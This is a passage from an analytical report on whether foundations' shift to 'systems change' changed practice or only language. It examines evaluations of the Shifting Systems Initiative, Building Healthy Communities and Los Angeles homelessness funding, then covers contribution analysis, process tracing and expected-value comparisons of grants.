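The evaluators also found a few cases where the initiative affected practice. Staff of the Arturo Sesana Foundation brought a systems map they had drawn themselves to a 2019 workshop and realized it left out how other people saw the system. In 2020 they started again and involved those people from the beginning. Their representative said the workshop had also changed which initiatives the foundation supported. Another organization received funding through the same workshop.

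The initiative hoped its published case studies would attract money to the organizations they described, but Arranz and colleagues found little evidence that this happened. They say they couldn't systematically assess changes in funding patterns, so their finding about talk and practice also rests on what people told them rather than on grant records.

There are other reasons for caution. The initiative commissioned the evaluation, and 10 of the 37 interviews were with people directly involved in the initiative. The finding is unflattering to funders, but it helps justify the work of an organization whose job is to change them. The evaluation had no comparison group or earlier measurement, and it doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. The evaluators also sought out people who approach systems change from a concern with justice. Some participants thought even pooled funds and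 general operating support were too modest, so those who said little has changed may have meant that not enough has.

Even with these limits, the evaluation is better evidence than Kramer's interviews because it includes people who receive money from foundations or watch them from outside. Language probably changed more than practice, but these interviews can't establish whether relabeling accounts for most or only some of the change.

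The initiative's success may have encouraged foundations to relabel their work. Rob Ricigliano, the Omidyar Group's systems coach, credited its reports with making systems work safer for foundations to try, until "it became a risk not to do it." A foundation that fears looking out of date can remove that risk most easily by adopting the vocabulary.

### Five ideas of what would count

Arranz and colleagues identified five assumptions about how funders can change systems. This report adds the last column below, which suggests what might appear in a foundation's grant records if the foundation acted on each assumption.

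| How systems change | What the funder does | What might change in its grants |
|---|---|---|
| By working together | Collaborates with other foundations and across sectors | More money goes through joint funds |
| By seeing the system | Uses maps and other tools, and teaches them to others | Grants go to points the analysis identified |
| By scaling | Finds innovators and helps them expand | Successful groups receive larger grants |
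| By shifting power | Supports social movements and disadvantaged groups | New groups receive money, and communities help choose them |
| By changing ourselves | Confronts racism and unequal power inside the foundation | Grantees have more freedom and a closer relationship with the funder |

These assumptions are often unspoken and can conflict. If a foundation funds the expansion of a tutoring program from 400 pupils to 4,000, someone who believes in scaling could count the grant as systems change, but someone who wants to shift power would see a larger version of the same program.

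This complicates the relabeling test, because the coders have to know which idea of systems change to use. The 6-point rise in the example might be 20 points under the scaling assumption and 1 point under the power assumption. Researchers could code every grant under all five ideas and publish each result. They would then know whether people disagree about what foundations did or only about what to call it.

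Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, the initiative's host, later blurred these differences. *Philanthropy Needs More Walk, Less Talk to Create Systems Change* (2024) repeats the evaluators' main finding, then presents the five assumptions as recommendations for moving from talk to action. It concludes that funders already know how to create systems change. But Arranz and colleagues wrote that the field was having trouble agreeing on evidence of what works, and that conflicting assumptions could frustrate a foundation's staff. A foundation told to follow all five assumptions still has to decide whether to spend its money on expanding a proven program or on a movement that has never received a grant.

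### Who pays for new language?

Arranz and colleagues list three harms that foundations cause when they describe old grants in new terms. Applicants and grantees have to rewrite their own materials to fit the funder's new framework and gain nothing from it. Funders become less accountable for their effects. And organizations working on more fundamental change struggle to raise money.

The burden on applicants is the easiest to estimate. If 200 organizations each spend 10 hours fitting their proposals to a new framework, they use 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. That might be worthwhile if the framework led to better grants, but if funders changed only their language, the same organizations would receive the same money.

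The new language may also make funders less accountable. When a foundation replaces "education" and "housing" with "equitable systems" in its annual report, outsiders can no longer easily compare the new budget with the old one. The foundation could prevent this by publishing its budget under both sets of categories for a few years.

The evidence for the third harm is weaker. Interviewees said that organizations doing this work have trouble raising money, but small and radical groups have always had this problem, so relabeling may not be the cause. Relabeling would make the problem worse if donors saw the growing totals for "systems change" and concluded that these groups already had enough support. The evaluators don't show that donors reasoned this way.

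According to Arranz and colleagues' summary, interviewees who worked on deeper change thought practice lags behind language because of mental models, power and relationships, rather than a lack of skills, frameworks or evidence. Several interviewees named boards as an obstacle, and some saw a widening gap between cautious trustees and staff who wanted to change more. This fits how foundations work, since the board controls the budget and may not attend the workshops.

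But the theory leaves out a simpler possibility, that some trustees understand systems change and doubt it is a better use of their money. The evaluators themselves report that the field lacks a shared body of evidence, so a trustee who asks for evidence before approving a ten-year commitment isn't necessarily relying on an old mental model. Interviews with trustees who considered the approach and rejected it would help separate the two explanations.

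### Did general operating support increase?

The terms of a grant are easier to count than its aims. One useful measure is the share of grants that are both multiyear and unrestricted. Funders call these grants multiyear general operating support. Researchers have to count them directly, because 60 percent of a foundation's grants could be multiyear and 40 percent unrestricted without any grant being both.

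In a study published in 2020 by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies foundations, nonprofit leaders overwhelmingly named multiyear general operating support as one of the most helpful kinds of funding, but most of the foundation CEOs said they gave it to no more than a quarter of their grantees. *The Funder's Palette* (Ridgway and Cain, 2026), a paper for FSG, cites this as a sign that foundations have "significant room to grow". The 2020 figure is a useful baseline, but it can't show what foundations did afterward. Measuring the change would require comparing it with answers from similar foundations in 2025 or 2026.

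There are reasons to expect an increase in flexible funding. Hundreds of funders, encouraged by the Ford Foundation, signed the pandemic pledge to loosen grant terms, though this doesn't show how many grants changed. Ridgway and Cain say funders have rapidly adopted multiyear, unrestricted funding since then, but they don't give a rate. Arranz and colleagues say only that the pandemic pushed many funders toward flexibility "at least for the duration".

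If the share did rise, systems-change frameworks probably weren't the main reason. The pandemic made many project plans impossible to carry out, such as workshops at youth centers that had closed, and funders could see this without a theory of systems. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project in the United States and the Open and Trusting initiative in Britain were also campaigning for unrestricted grants. Arranz and colleagues credit both with building interest in flexible funding, along with MacKenzie Scott, a billionaire known for large unrestricted gifts. The timing fits these explanations better, because FSG published its six conditions two years before the pandemic and the wave of pledges came only after it began.

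The frameworks may still have helped. The Shifting Systems Initiative had been asking for longer and more flexible grants for several years before 2020, and some foundations may have signed the pledge more readily because of it. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing 50 foundations that adopted systems-change strategies before the pandemic with 50 similar ones that didn't. If the share of multiyear general operating support rose from 12 to 24 percent in the first group and from 12 to 22 percent in the second, about 10 points of the first group's 12-point increase would probably have happened anyway. The other 2 might reflect the kind of foundation that likes systems change rather than the effect of the strategy.

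Participants in the evaluation said the pandemic sped up interest in systems change in Brazil and Colombia. In India, however, it interrupted the discussion, and foundations turned to short-term relief.

General operating support is also an imperfect sign of systems change. A food bank can receive five years of unrestricted money and spend all of it on food. This would change how the foundation treats the food bank, perhaps very much for the better, but it wouldn't change why people are hungry. A study of relabeling should therefore report the aims and the terms of grants separately.

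### When does funding a program count?

Ridgway and Cain's paper, which FSG published in August 2026, is a recent guide to what systems-change funders can do. It updates research from 2017 and describes ten approaches:

- Strengthening organizations
- Developing leaders
- Generating knowledge
- Shifting narratives
- Amplifying community power
- Cultivating collaboration
- Organizing funders
- Shaping markets
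- Advocating for policy change
- "Being the change", which concerns how a foundation listens and uses its power

Ridgway and Cain suggest tactics for each approach. The first tactic they list under strengthening organizations is "Fund programs", with a health clinic and a mobile health care van as examples. This is hard to reconcile with the definition FSG used in 2018, because a van can treat patients for years without changing the conditions that left them without a doctor.

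The charitable reading is that programs are one part of a mix. Ridgway and Cain say that some of the best examples coordinate two or three approaches. Kramer had written years earlier that nonprofit programs and direct services are part of systems change. The van's staff might record why patients missed earlier appointments, and an advocacy group could use those records to argue for a new bus route or longer clinic hours.

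Their fullest example supports this reading. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation had long funded programs for young people in foster care in New York City. It then paid for the development of Fair Futures, which gives these young people individual coaches and tutors up to age 26. It and other funders also supported a coalition of more than 100 organizations and a youth advisory board that lobbied officials, and the city eventually began to pay for the coaching. The program gave the coalition a specific request, which the city could budget for much more easily than a general call for "a better foster care system."

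But the example also looks a lot like the model Kramer's CEOs said they had left behind. Foundations developed a program, evaluated it and persuaded government to expand it. The main difference is that the Hilton Foundation and its partners didn't assume good results would be enough, so they also paid for the coalition and the lobbying. That is a sensible improvement, but a smaller one than the CEOs described.

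On a critical reading, the framework makes relabeling very easy. Almost every foundation funds programs and so can find its work on the list. Ridgway and Cain end by asking readers which of the ten approaches they already use. A foundation that pays only for mobile clinics could answer "strengthening organizations" and count all its grants as systems change. The foundation in the earlier example could raise its own figure from 65 percent to 100 percent, while the coders would still find 26 percent.

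Ridgway and Cain seem to recognize the difference. When they discuss strengthening organizations, they call program grants the long-dominant model and say that many foundations are now shifting from them to supporting the organizations behind the programs. It is odd, then, that they list program grants as the first tactic. They also don't say how many foundations are making this shift. They asked colleagues and partners for the most inspiring recent examples and interviewed more than 20 foundation leaders, which is a reasonable way to collect ideas but can't show what a typical foundation does.

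In *Beyond the Buzzword*, an opinion piece for IVAR, a British charity that researches voluntary organizations, former intern Lara Bautista warns that systems change could become a "fuzzword". She takes the term from Andrea Cornwall, who writes on international development, and uses it for language so open to interpretation that people can avoid clear commitments. Bautista has no data on how often this happens, but a category that includes both a tenants' union and a clinic van comes close to her description.

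Both readings can be right, depending on how a foundation uses the paper. It is useful as a list of options that reminds staff they can do more than fund programs, but it excludes too little to work well as a definition. A foundation could fix this by counting a program grant as systems change only if staff had written down which condition the program was meant to help change and which other work would use its results. For our foundation, tutoring suspended boys would count if a parents' group planned to take the results to the school board and ask for a narrower discipline code. Without such a plan, the tutoring might still be a good grant, but the foundation should record it as tutoring.

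## Did programs built on systems change get better results?

A foundation can change every grant it makes without doing more good. The examples in FSG's 2018 paper are a reasonable place to look for results. Kania and colleagues picked cases that seemed to be going well, so the sample is biased toward success, but eight years later some of those cases have numerical results.

### Building Healthy Communities

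The longest of these programs was Building Healthy Communities, which the California Endowment ran from 2010 to 2020 in 14 California communities with poor health and few resources. The Endowment, the state's largest private health foundation, planned to spend $1 billion. *Toward Health and Racial Equity* (Farrow, Rogers and Henderson-Frakes, 2020) puts the final total at $1.75 billion, while a teaching case by Evaluation Roundtable (2023) gives $1.78 billion and 743 grantees.

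The initiative began eight years before FSG published the six conditions, so nobody designed it around them. Kania and colleagues fitted the framework to it afterward. They already knew the initiative. According to FSG's *Assessing the Building Healthy Communities Initiative's Progress*, the Endowment had hired the firm to review its strategy three years after the launch.

The original plan had ten outcomes, a logic model and four big results. According to Giving Compass, a website for donors, the four results included regular primary care for every child and an end to the rise in childhood obesity. Residents objected to the plan. Hanh Cao Yu, the Endowment's chief learning officer, admits in her introduction to the report by Farrow and colleagues that the foundation had prescribed outcomes internally, and that its partners told it to support their priorities instead of setting them. The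 Endowment then adopted new goals: building "people power", passing policies that protect health, and changing how the public explains why some people are healthier than others. On its page *Building Healthy Communities*, the California Endowment calls people power its most important lesson and says "this wasn't our initial hypothesis".

The residents may well have been right, and a foundation deserves no credit for sticking to a bad target. But the change makes the initiative harder to judge. Farrow and colleagues describe power-building as both a means to better health and an end in itself. If it is an end, building power counts as a success even if nobody's health improves. Showing that it also works as a means requires evidence that the power led to policies and that those policies improved health. A funder that changes its goals halfway can avoid this problem by continuing to report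 on the original ones.

Kania and colleagues credit the initiative with more than 100 policy victories in its first five years. This total is hard to use because it counts a city's new rule about a park the same as a state law affecting thousands of families. The grants also weren't the only cause of these victories. The California Endowment's *2010-2020 BHC Dashboard* points out that participants paid for their lobbying with money from elsewhere, and Farrow and colleagues say that the initiative was only part of a much larger movement.

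The most important victories were in health insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 left out immigrants without legal status. The Endowment's board set up a special fund for coverage, and the foundation ran a campaign called Health4All. California opened its public insurance to undocumented children in 2016 and approved coverage for young adults in 2019. The state was about to add older people in 2020 when the pandemic left it without the money. Anthony Wright, who ran the consumer group Health Access California, told Farrow and colleagues that the debate had moved from whether to cover everyone to how to do it, and that he saw this change "in people's hearts and minds".

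This looks like the sequence FSG's framework predicts, in which people's assumptions shift and a lasting policy follows. The policy held for a few years, and California extended coverage to older undocumented immigrants in 2022 and to the remaining adults in 2024. Then, in January 2026, the state stopped enrolling new undocumented adults, though children could still join. Perhaps beliefs hadn't shifted as far as Wright thought. But the coverage had also cost more than expected and the state faced a deficit, so legislators may have stopped enrollment to save money even if they still believed that everyone deserves insurance.

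School discipline raises a similar problem. Kania and colleagues write that reducing excessive suspensions "depended on establishing a new narrative among school principals". The Endowment publicized research showing that young men of color were suspended disproportionately and that suspension didn't improve their behavior, and thousands of young people attended school board hearings. But the law changed in the same years. From 2015, California barred schools from suspending children in the earliest grades for "willful defiance", and it later extended the ban to older pupils. The campaign may deserve credit for the law, but principals had to obey it whatever they believed, so fewer suspensions don't show that they changed their minds.

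The claim about power can be checked against a comparison group. The Endowment spent more than $229 million on organizing, voter engagement and similar work in the 14 communities. Researchers compared voter turnout there in eight elections from 2012 to 2018 with turnout in other California neighborhoods, weighted to resemble the 14 communities at the start. They adjusted for unemployment, home ownership, race and English proficiency. Each additional dollar per adult was associated with turnout 0.31 percentage points higher in 2012 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.39). The association was weaker in later elections but still positive.

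This is much better evidence than a list of victories, though it has weaknesses. The researchers had no data on what other funders spent, and the Endowment may have given more to places whose organizers were already strong. Turnout is also an odd measure of organizing, because the researchers calculated it as a share of registered voters. If 5,500 of a neighborhood's 10,000 registered voters go to the polls, turnout is 55 percent. If organizers register another 1,000 people and 400 of them vote, turnout falls to 53.6 percent even though more people voted. The method could miss some of the initiative's success. And many of the people the initiative most wanted to help, including teenagers and immigrants without citizenship, can't vote.

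The theory was that organizing would increase participation, participation would change policies, and new policies would improve health. The turnout comparison tests only the first step. Farrow and colleagues interviewed 40 people, some of them Endowment staff, to learn what the initiative had contributed to the movement for health equity and what others could learn from it, not whether residents got healthier. Health often changes slowly, and a coverage law from 2019 could hardly have shown its effects by 2020. Still, the Endowment originally thought ten years was long enough to make progress against childhood obesity. Someone could compare obesity rates in the 14 communities with those in similar places, as the turnout researchers did with voting.

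### Homelessness in Los Angeles

Kania and colleagues claim more for the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation's work on chronic homelessness in Los Angeles. The city controlled housing, the county controlled social services, and by their account the two governments "had never worked together". The foundation brought officials from both together, and they produced a joint plan. The city would issue a $1.2 billion bond for 10,000 homes, and a county sales tax would raise $355 million a year for services to go with them.

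This is an exaggeration. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority is a joint agency of the city and the county, and Mayor Karen Bass said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Los Angeles homeless population increases for first time in two years* (2026) that the city had relied on it for thirty years. The foundation may well have introduced officials who had never spoken, a smaller achievement that could still have mattered a great deal. The county tax needed two-thirds of the vote in 2017 and got about 69 percent, so the joint plan could have decided the result even if it increased public support only modestly.

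Voters approved the bond in November 2016. Three years later the city had committed nearly all the money but hadn't finished a single project, according to The Real Deal's *LA has now funded 8.5K units of affordable housing through $1.2B bond* (2019). KCRW's *Prop HHH finally pays off* reported that 37 buildings with nearly 2,300 supportive homes were open by the end of 2022. The latest official figures, in the City of Los Angeles' *Proposition HHH Quarterly Report* (2026), show that the bond had helped fund 8,630 homes by the end of 2025, of which 6,374 were open and 2,256 were unfinished. Thirteen of the 31 unfinished projects were less than half built.

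Nine years after the vote, Los Angeles had opened almost two-thirds of the 10,000 homes promised to voters. A housing official told Shelterforce, a housing magazine, that the city would exceed its goal, with about 12,000 new homes over ten years. But she attributed only about 8,000 of these to the bond, beyond the earlier rate of building, and another 1,000 to a state program that converts hotels. The city might have built the rest anyway.

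The total also includes homes that aren't for homeless people. In the first nine projects, 417 of 615 units were supportive housing, which comes with social services. Another 187 were ordinary affordable apartments, and 11 were for building managers. Some finished buildings have also stood partly empty. Tenants had leased only 55 of 98 apartments in a building on East 7th Street more than five years after it opened, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Lease Up Status of Proposition HHH Permanent Supportive Housing Loan Program Projects* (2026). The first three buildings on that list were full.

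The Los Angeles City Controller found that the average cost of homes under construction rose from $531,000 in 2020 to $596,846 in 2021, and that 14 percent of those homes cost more than $700,000 each. The bond lends developers an average of $132,000 per home, according to the Los Angeles Housing Department's *HHH Progress Dashboard* (2026), and they have to find the rest elsewhere. At the 2021 average cost, 8,630 homes would need about $4 billion from other sources. If some of that money would otherwise have paid for affordable housing elsewhere, the bond added fewer homes than the official count.

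Meanwhile, the number of homeless people in the city rose by 59 percent from 2016 to 2026, according to LAist's *After 2 years of declines, the number of people living on LA's streets rose* (2026). It peaked in 2023, then fell for two years. In January 2026 volunteers counted 45,194 homeless people in the city and 73,040 in the county, increases of 3.4 and 1.2 percent, both within the margin of error. Mike Bonin, a former city councilman, called the counts "not the most credible numbers in the world". The counts cover only a few nights and miss people staying with friends.

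The increase since 2016 doesn't prove that the plan failed, because there might be several thousand more people on the street without it. The number of people becoming homeless has been very large. The homeless services agency says that in 2025, 55,691 people sought its help for the first time, or for the first time in two years, while it found permanent housing for 23,532. The Signal's *Homeless count reports reduction in Santa Clarita, uptick countywide* (2026) quotes the agency's ratio of 2.37 newly homeless people for every person housed.

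That ratio shows that the agency is overwhelmed, but it doesn't measure how fast homelessness is growing. If it covered every way into and out of homelessness, the county's total would have grown by about 32,000 in a year, but it grew by fewer than 1,000. Most of the difference must be people who found a place on their own, moved away, died, or were never in the count.

In the latest setback, the agency housed about 5,100 fewer people than in 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the drop came from one program, which helps people rent private apartments for up to two years. Its budget fell from $240 million to $123 million. LA County Homeless Services & Housing (2026) attributed the results to state and federal cuts, "not a local strategy failure". This is only partly convincing, because LAist found that the agency's total budget stayed roughly flat, with city and federal money making up for most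 of what the state withdrew. Either someone chose to let the rental program shrink, or the new money came with conditions that ruled out spending it there.

The rental program may also be a cheaper way to house people quickly. Its 2024 budget of $240 million would have built about 400 homes at the 2021 average cost, and the program newly housed 10,308 people in calendar year 2024. This comparison is inexact because the budget year differs from the calendar year. It also understates the value of new buildings, which may last for decades, while the subsidies run out and many tenants then need help again. But a city that needs both should know roughly how much housing each provides for the money, and the 2018 paper's account of relationships doesn't help with that estimate.

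The plan created funding and housing, which mostly helped more people leave homelessness. A systems-change funder would normally call that treating the effects rather than changing the conditions that hold homelessness in place. The agency says the county lacks more than 473,000 affordable homes and that a household needs $110,000 a year to afford the average rent. The 8,630 homes are less than 2 percent of that shortage. The agreement that Kania and colleagues describe didn't cover the zoning rules that keep housing scarce.

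The political support has lasted better. Voters approved another city tax in 2022 and another county tax in 2024, and with the 2017 tax these have raised about $6 billion. Cooperation between the city and county has not held up as well, even though relationships between officials had improved. After audits in 2024 and 2025 found serious accounting problems at the joint agency, the mayor proposed that the city stop using it. In June 2026 the federal housing department cut off the agency's funding, and the agency sued.

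### Two more examples from the 2018 paper

The Road Map Project began in 2010 in south Seattle and the suburbs to its south. It brought together school districts, colleges, funders and community groups around shared goals and data. Kania and colleagues credit the first phase with contributing to a large increase in high school graduation rates but give no figures. Graduation rates were also rising in most of the United States, and the national rate went from 79 percent in 2011 to 85 percent in 2017, according to federal statistics. Unless rates near Seattle rose clearly more than those in similar districts, the project may have contributed little to the increase.

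Kania and colleagues are more candid about race. They say that disparities weren't closing, which can easily happen even when every group improves. If graduation rises from 80 to 86 percent among white students and from 60 to 66 percent among Black students, the gap is still 20 points. They also say that residents felt the project ignored their views. In response, the project's original leaders, who ran powerful institutions, stepped aside for a team drawn from the communities. Kania and colleagues present this as a deeper kind of change, but they published too soon to know whether it narrowed the disparities. The one measured success they report came before this shift in power, although their framework suggests that the shift should matter more.

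They came closer to a prediction about the Affordable Care Act, arguing in 2018 that the law remained "at risk" because its supporters hadn't changed how lawmakers, business leaders and the public thought about uninsured people. The law had already survived a serious attack in July 2017, when the Senate rejected a limited repeal by 51 votes to 49. Later that year Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance. In 2021 the Supreme Court turned away another challenge to the law.

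Worse setbacks came in 2025, when Congress passed a budget law that will require many adults covered by the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to show that they work or study. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law as a whole would leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034. The larger subsidies that Congress had introduced in 2021 for people who buy their own insurance also expired at the end of 2025, and many of these buyers faced much higher bills in January 2026.

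Public opinion of the Affordable Care Act moved in the wrong direction for Kania and colleagues' explanation. In polls by KFF, a health policy research organization, Americans were about evenly divided on the law at the start of 2017, when it survived, but more than 60 percent viewed it favorably by 2025, when Congress weakened it. Liking the law isn't quite the same as believing that everyone deserves care, and Kania and colleagues were also thinking of lawmakers. Even so, if public beliefs protect policies, we should have expected the law to be safer when more people liked it.

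The votes and the wording of the law explain more. In 2017 three Republican senators voted against their party's repeal bill, which would have passed if any one of them had supported it. The extra subsidies had an expiry date, so in 2025 opponents could end them by not acting. The original subsidies had no expiry date, and they continued. An expiry date is a rule in Meadows's terms and a policy in FSG's, which puts it on the level where changes supposedly don't last by themselves. A funder that wanted to protect the extra subsidies might have done more good by funding work on the expiry date than by funding a new public narrative. "At risk" is also too vague a prediction to be proved wrong, since almost any large program is at risk from some future Congress.

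### Two wider comparisons

We can't judge how such work usually turns out from four examples chosen by a framework's authors. Two larger efforts provide some evidence, although neither tests the six conditions directly.

The first is a 2018 study of collective impact, the approach the Road Map Project used. In this approach, organizations agree on common goals and measures, and a central staff coordinates them. Two evaluation firms, ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute, examined 25 initiatives and visited eight of them. They concluded that the approach had contributed, to varying degrees, to changes in people's lives at many of the sites. The Collective Impact Forum, which FSG helps to run, commissioned the study.

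All 25 initiatives in the study had been running for at least three years, so it left out any that collapsed sooner. It also had no comparison group of places that tried something else. Suppose 100 cities start such an initiative, 60 of the initiatives collapse within three years, and 20 of the remaining 40 succeed. A study of the remaining 40 would find a success rate of 50 percent, but a foundation deciding whether to start one should expect 20 percent. The study is more useful for learning how successful initiatives worked than for estimating how often initiatives succeed.

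New Futures, an earlier initiative of the Annie E. Casey Foundation, had much less success. In the late 1980s the foundation offered several mid-sized American cities roughly $10 million each over five years. It wanted fewer teenagers to drop out of school, become pregnant or end up without work. Each city had to set up a collaborative of officials, business leaders and others to reorganize schools and services around young people's needs, rather than merely add programs.

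This was close to what funders now call systems change, and it came three decades before FSG's paper. The Center for the Study of Social Policy, which later published Farrow and colleagues' report on the California initiative, evaluated New Futures for the foundation. It found more discussion and cooperation among local leaders but little improvement in outcomes for teenagers. Julie White and Gary Wehlage, who also studied the collaboratives, thought the members were too far removed from the communities they were supposed to help. In 1995 the foundation published its own unusually frank account of the disappointment, *The Path of Most Resistance*.

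A supporter of the six conditions can reply that New Futures worked on relationships between powerful people but neglected power itself, which the California Endowment later learned to take seriously. That is a fair reading, but it also means that improving relationships, one of FSG's semi-explicit conditions, didn't help much on its own. Five years may also have been too short, but anyone who makes this excuse should say beforehand how many years would be enough.

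### How evaluators judge a contribution

Researchers estimated the effect of Building Healthy Communities on turnout by using neighborhoods outside the initiative, even though it had more than 10,000 grants, many partners and goals that changed along the way. The estimate is uncertain, but it does address cause and effect, which Kania and colleagues, discussing the same initiative, had earlier said traditional evaluation can't determine in systems change.

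The argument is stronger when there is nothing to compare. Only one Congress passes health laws, and a school district can't both keep and change its discipline code. Evaluators have long worked on this problem. In a 2012 report for Britain's Department for International Development, Elliot Stern and colleagues argued that a program is often one of several causes that together produce a result. An evaluator can ask whether the program was a necessary part of that combination without claiming that it produced the result alone, just as we say a match caused a fire that also needed fuel and oxygen.

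Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed in the late 1990s, is a routine for answering that question. Suppose our foundation paid a parents' group to campaign against suspensions for "defiance", and the school board later removed the word from the code. An evaluator would go through six steps:

1. State the question: did the campaign help persuade the board, and did the new code reduce suspensions?
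2. Write down the expected chain, from the grant to parents' testimony, the board's vote, principals' decisions and fewer suspensions. List other possible causes, such as a new state law or a lawsuit.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists for each link and each rival cause.
4. Write an account of what the campaign contributed and look for its weakest link.
5. Gather more evidence where the account is weak, for instance by interviewing board members who voted against the change.
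6. Revise the account, and drop the claim if the new evidence doesn't support it.

Judging whether a program caused a change depends mostly on checking what else could have caused it. If the state banned suspensions for defiance a month before the board voted, the parents' testimony probably made little difference.

Process tracing, a method from political science, helps with the third and fifth steps. Evaluators ask how likely they would be to find a piece of evidence if the campaign had influenced the board, and how likely if it hadn't. Suppose our evaluator starts out thinking the campaign is as likely to have influenced the board as not. The percentages in the middle columns below are her judgments, and the last two columns are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

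| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the campaign mattered | Chance if it didn't | New probability if she finds it | New probability if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board members heard from the parents before they voted | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| The new code copies a sentence the parents drafted | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

Political scientists call the first of these a hoop test. Failing it seriously weakens the claim, but passing proves little because board members hear from many people. The copied sentence is a "smoking gun". Finding it is strong evidence for the claim, but its absence doesn't seriously weaken it, since the board could have been persuaded and still used its own lawyer's wording.

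This probability is less precise than it looks, because it depends on the evaluator's guess about how likely a board that had already made up its mind would be to copy the parents' sentence to save time. If she puts that chance at 15 percent instead of 2 percent, finding the sentence raises her probability only to 73 percent. She should write down her numbers before she looks for the sentence, and ideally ask someone who doubts the campaign to suggest numbers too. Whom she interviews also matters, because grantees hope for another grant, and a board member may prefer to say that she listened to parents than that she feared a lawsuit.

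Even when used well, these methods can't establish how large an effect was. The evaluator may be almost certain that the parents influenced the vote and still not know whether the new code prevented 5 suspensions or 500. To find out, she would need suspension figures from similar districts that kept their old codes, or at least a long record from before the change. She also can't learn from one campaign whether the next district would respond the same way, and she can only test the rival explanations that someone thought of.

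These limits matter when a foundation has to choose between grants. Suppose a $300,000 campaign contributed to a new code, and $300,000 of tutoring would have kept 200 boys from falling behind. If the board knows only that the campaign contributed, it can't tell which was the better grant. The search for patterns that Kania and colleagues recommend can help staff adjust a program while it is running. But they also claim that the Hilton Foundation's work in Los Angeles had far more impact than its grants, and neither contribution analysis nor process tracing can measure the size of an impact. To support that claim, someone would have to estimate how much the city and county would have raised and built without the foundation's work.

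## Is a deeper intervention a better use of a grant?

A foundation has to guess how much good a grant will do before making it. Many systems-change funders assume that a deeper intervention, such as one aimed at rules or beliefs, will do more good than paying for a service. Meadows's ranking, which seems to support this assumption, covers only leverage, or how much changes if an attempt succeeds. The value of a grant also depends on the attempt's chance of success, how much the grant adds to that chance, what the grant costs, and how much damage it could do.

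### What a grant is worth

Suppose our foundation has $100,000 and two proposals. It measures the benefit of each in school days that pupils would otherwise lose to suspension. The shallow proposal would put a trained mediator in several schools. It has a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 days and otherwise saves none, so its expected value (the average result if the foundation made the same grant many times) is 500 days. The deep proposal is a campaign to change the state's law on suspensions. Success would save 20,000 days, but the grant would raise the chance of success by only 2 percentage points, so its expected value is 400 days.

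The campaign has twenty times the leverage and is still the slightly worse choice. It would break even with the mediator at 2.5 percentage points. The general rule is:

Value = (increase in the chance of success × gain) − (increase in the chance of harm × loss)

When the costs differ, the foundation divides each option's value by its cost. The value of funding the campaign depends on how much the grant increases its chance of winning. If that chance is 10 percent without the grant and 12 percent with it, the increase is 2 percentage points, and a funder who multiplies the gain by 12 percent instead will get 2,400 days, six times too many. The value of funding the mediator also depends on what would happen without the grant, which saves nothing if the district would have hired her anyway.

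If the grant also adds a 1 percent chance that the campaign angers legislators into passing a stricter law, under which pupils lose 20,000 days, the expected value falls by 200 days. The table shows how much the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions about the campaign grant | Expected days saved |
|---|---|
| Adds 2 points to the chance of success, no risk of harm | 400 |
| Adds 2.5 points, no risk of harm | 500 (same as the mediator) |
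| Adds 2 points, with a 1 percent chance of an equal loss | 200 |
| Adds 2 points, but a later repeal halves the gain | 200 |
| Adds 5 points, with a 1 percent chance of an equal loss | 800 |

A deeper intervention could plausibly do harm. Chung (2020), in *Systems Change Requires Systems Tools*, gives "zero tolerance" in schools and the No Child Left Behind law as examples of well-meant interventions that made things worse over time. Zero tolerance was a change of rules, and our foundation's campaign would be partly an attempt to undo it. Asiala (2022), in *Systems Change Is Harder Than It Looks*, also warns that systems tend to cancel out disturbances, so a reformer has to push hard, and a hard enough push may cause a sudden and very disruptive shift. A mediator who fails wastes the grant but is unlikely to raise suspensions across a whole state.

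A program officer can't tell a 2 percent chance from a 3 percent one. She is also likely to be too hopeful, because if she picks the campaign with the highest estimate out of ten, she has probably overestimated it. She can start instead from how often similar bills have passed. If 4 of 50 passed and the grant would pay for a tenth of the campaign, a crude first guess at the grant's effect is a tenth of 8 percent, or 0.8 percentage points. That makes the grant worth 160 days, and she would need a specific reason to think this campaign is three times better than usual.

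### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

This calculation compares two grants on a problem the funder has already chosen. Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker that used the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, considers the choice of problem the most important decision a philanthropist makes. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, it recommends comparing causes by criteria that stand in for cost-effectiveness. The usual three are importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how much progress more money or work would bring) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it).

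Some people define the three factors so that they can be multiplied together. Suppose pupils in the state lose 400,000 days a year to suspension, and funders already spend $2 million a year on the problem. Our $100,000 grant would add 5 percent to that spending. If each extra 1 percent of money solves 0.05 percent of the problem, the grant solves 0.25 percent of it, which prevents 1,000 lost days. If others were already spending $20 million, the same grant would add only 0.5 percent and prevent 100 lost days. The reasoning is that later money achieves less because early funders take the best opportunities.

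*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) applies the criteria to lead exposure, which does widespread damage to health and incomes, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Few funders work on it, and early evidence suggests that some interventions would help in the worst-affected places. Open Philanthropy supported early work on lead before finishing a definitive comparison of benefits and costs. The paper also describes a second test, in which a funder keeps comparing the next possible grant in each cause and moves money between causes until those grants offer similar expected benefits.

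These criteria leave out most of what a systems map is meant to show. A large, neglected problem can score well even if the usual remedy makes it worse, and the score doesn't show where to intervene. *Evaluation Frameworks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the three criteria a useful guide for choosing causes but argues that they don't match reality. They are particularly unreliable for campaigns that need a minimum amount of money to succeed. If it costs $1.5 million to put a measure on the ballot, a campaign that raises only $1 million achieves nothing, and the most valuable grant may be the last one, made when the cause looks least neglected.

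A ranking by leverage has the opposite gap, because it leaves out cost and what other people are already paying for. A foundation could sensibly use the first method to choose a problem and the ranking by leverage to find candidates for grants, but it would still have to estimate what each candidate is worth.

### Should funders scale what works instead?

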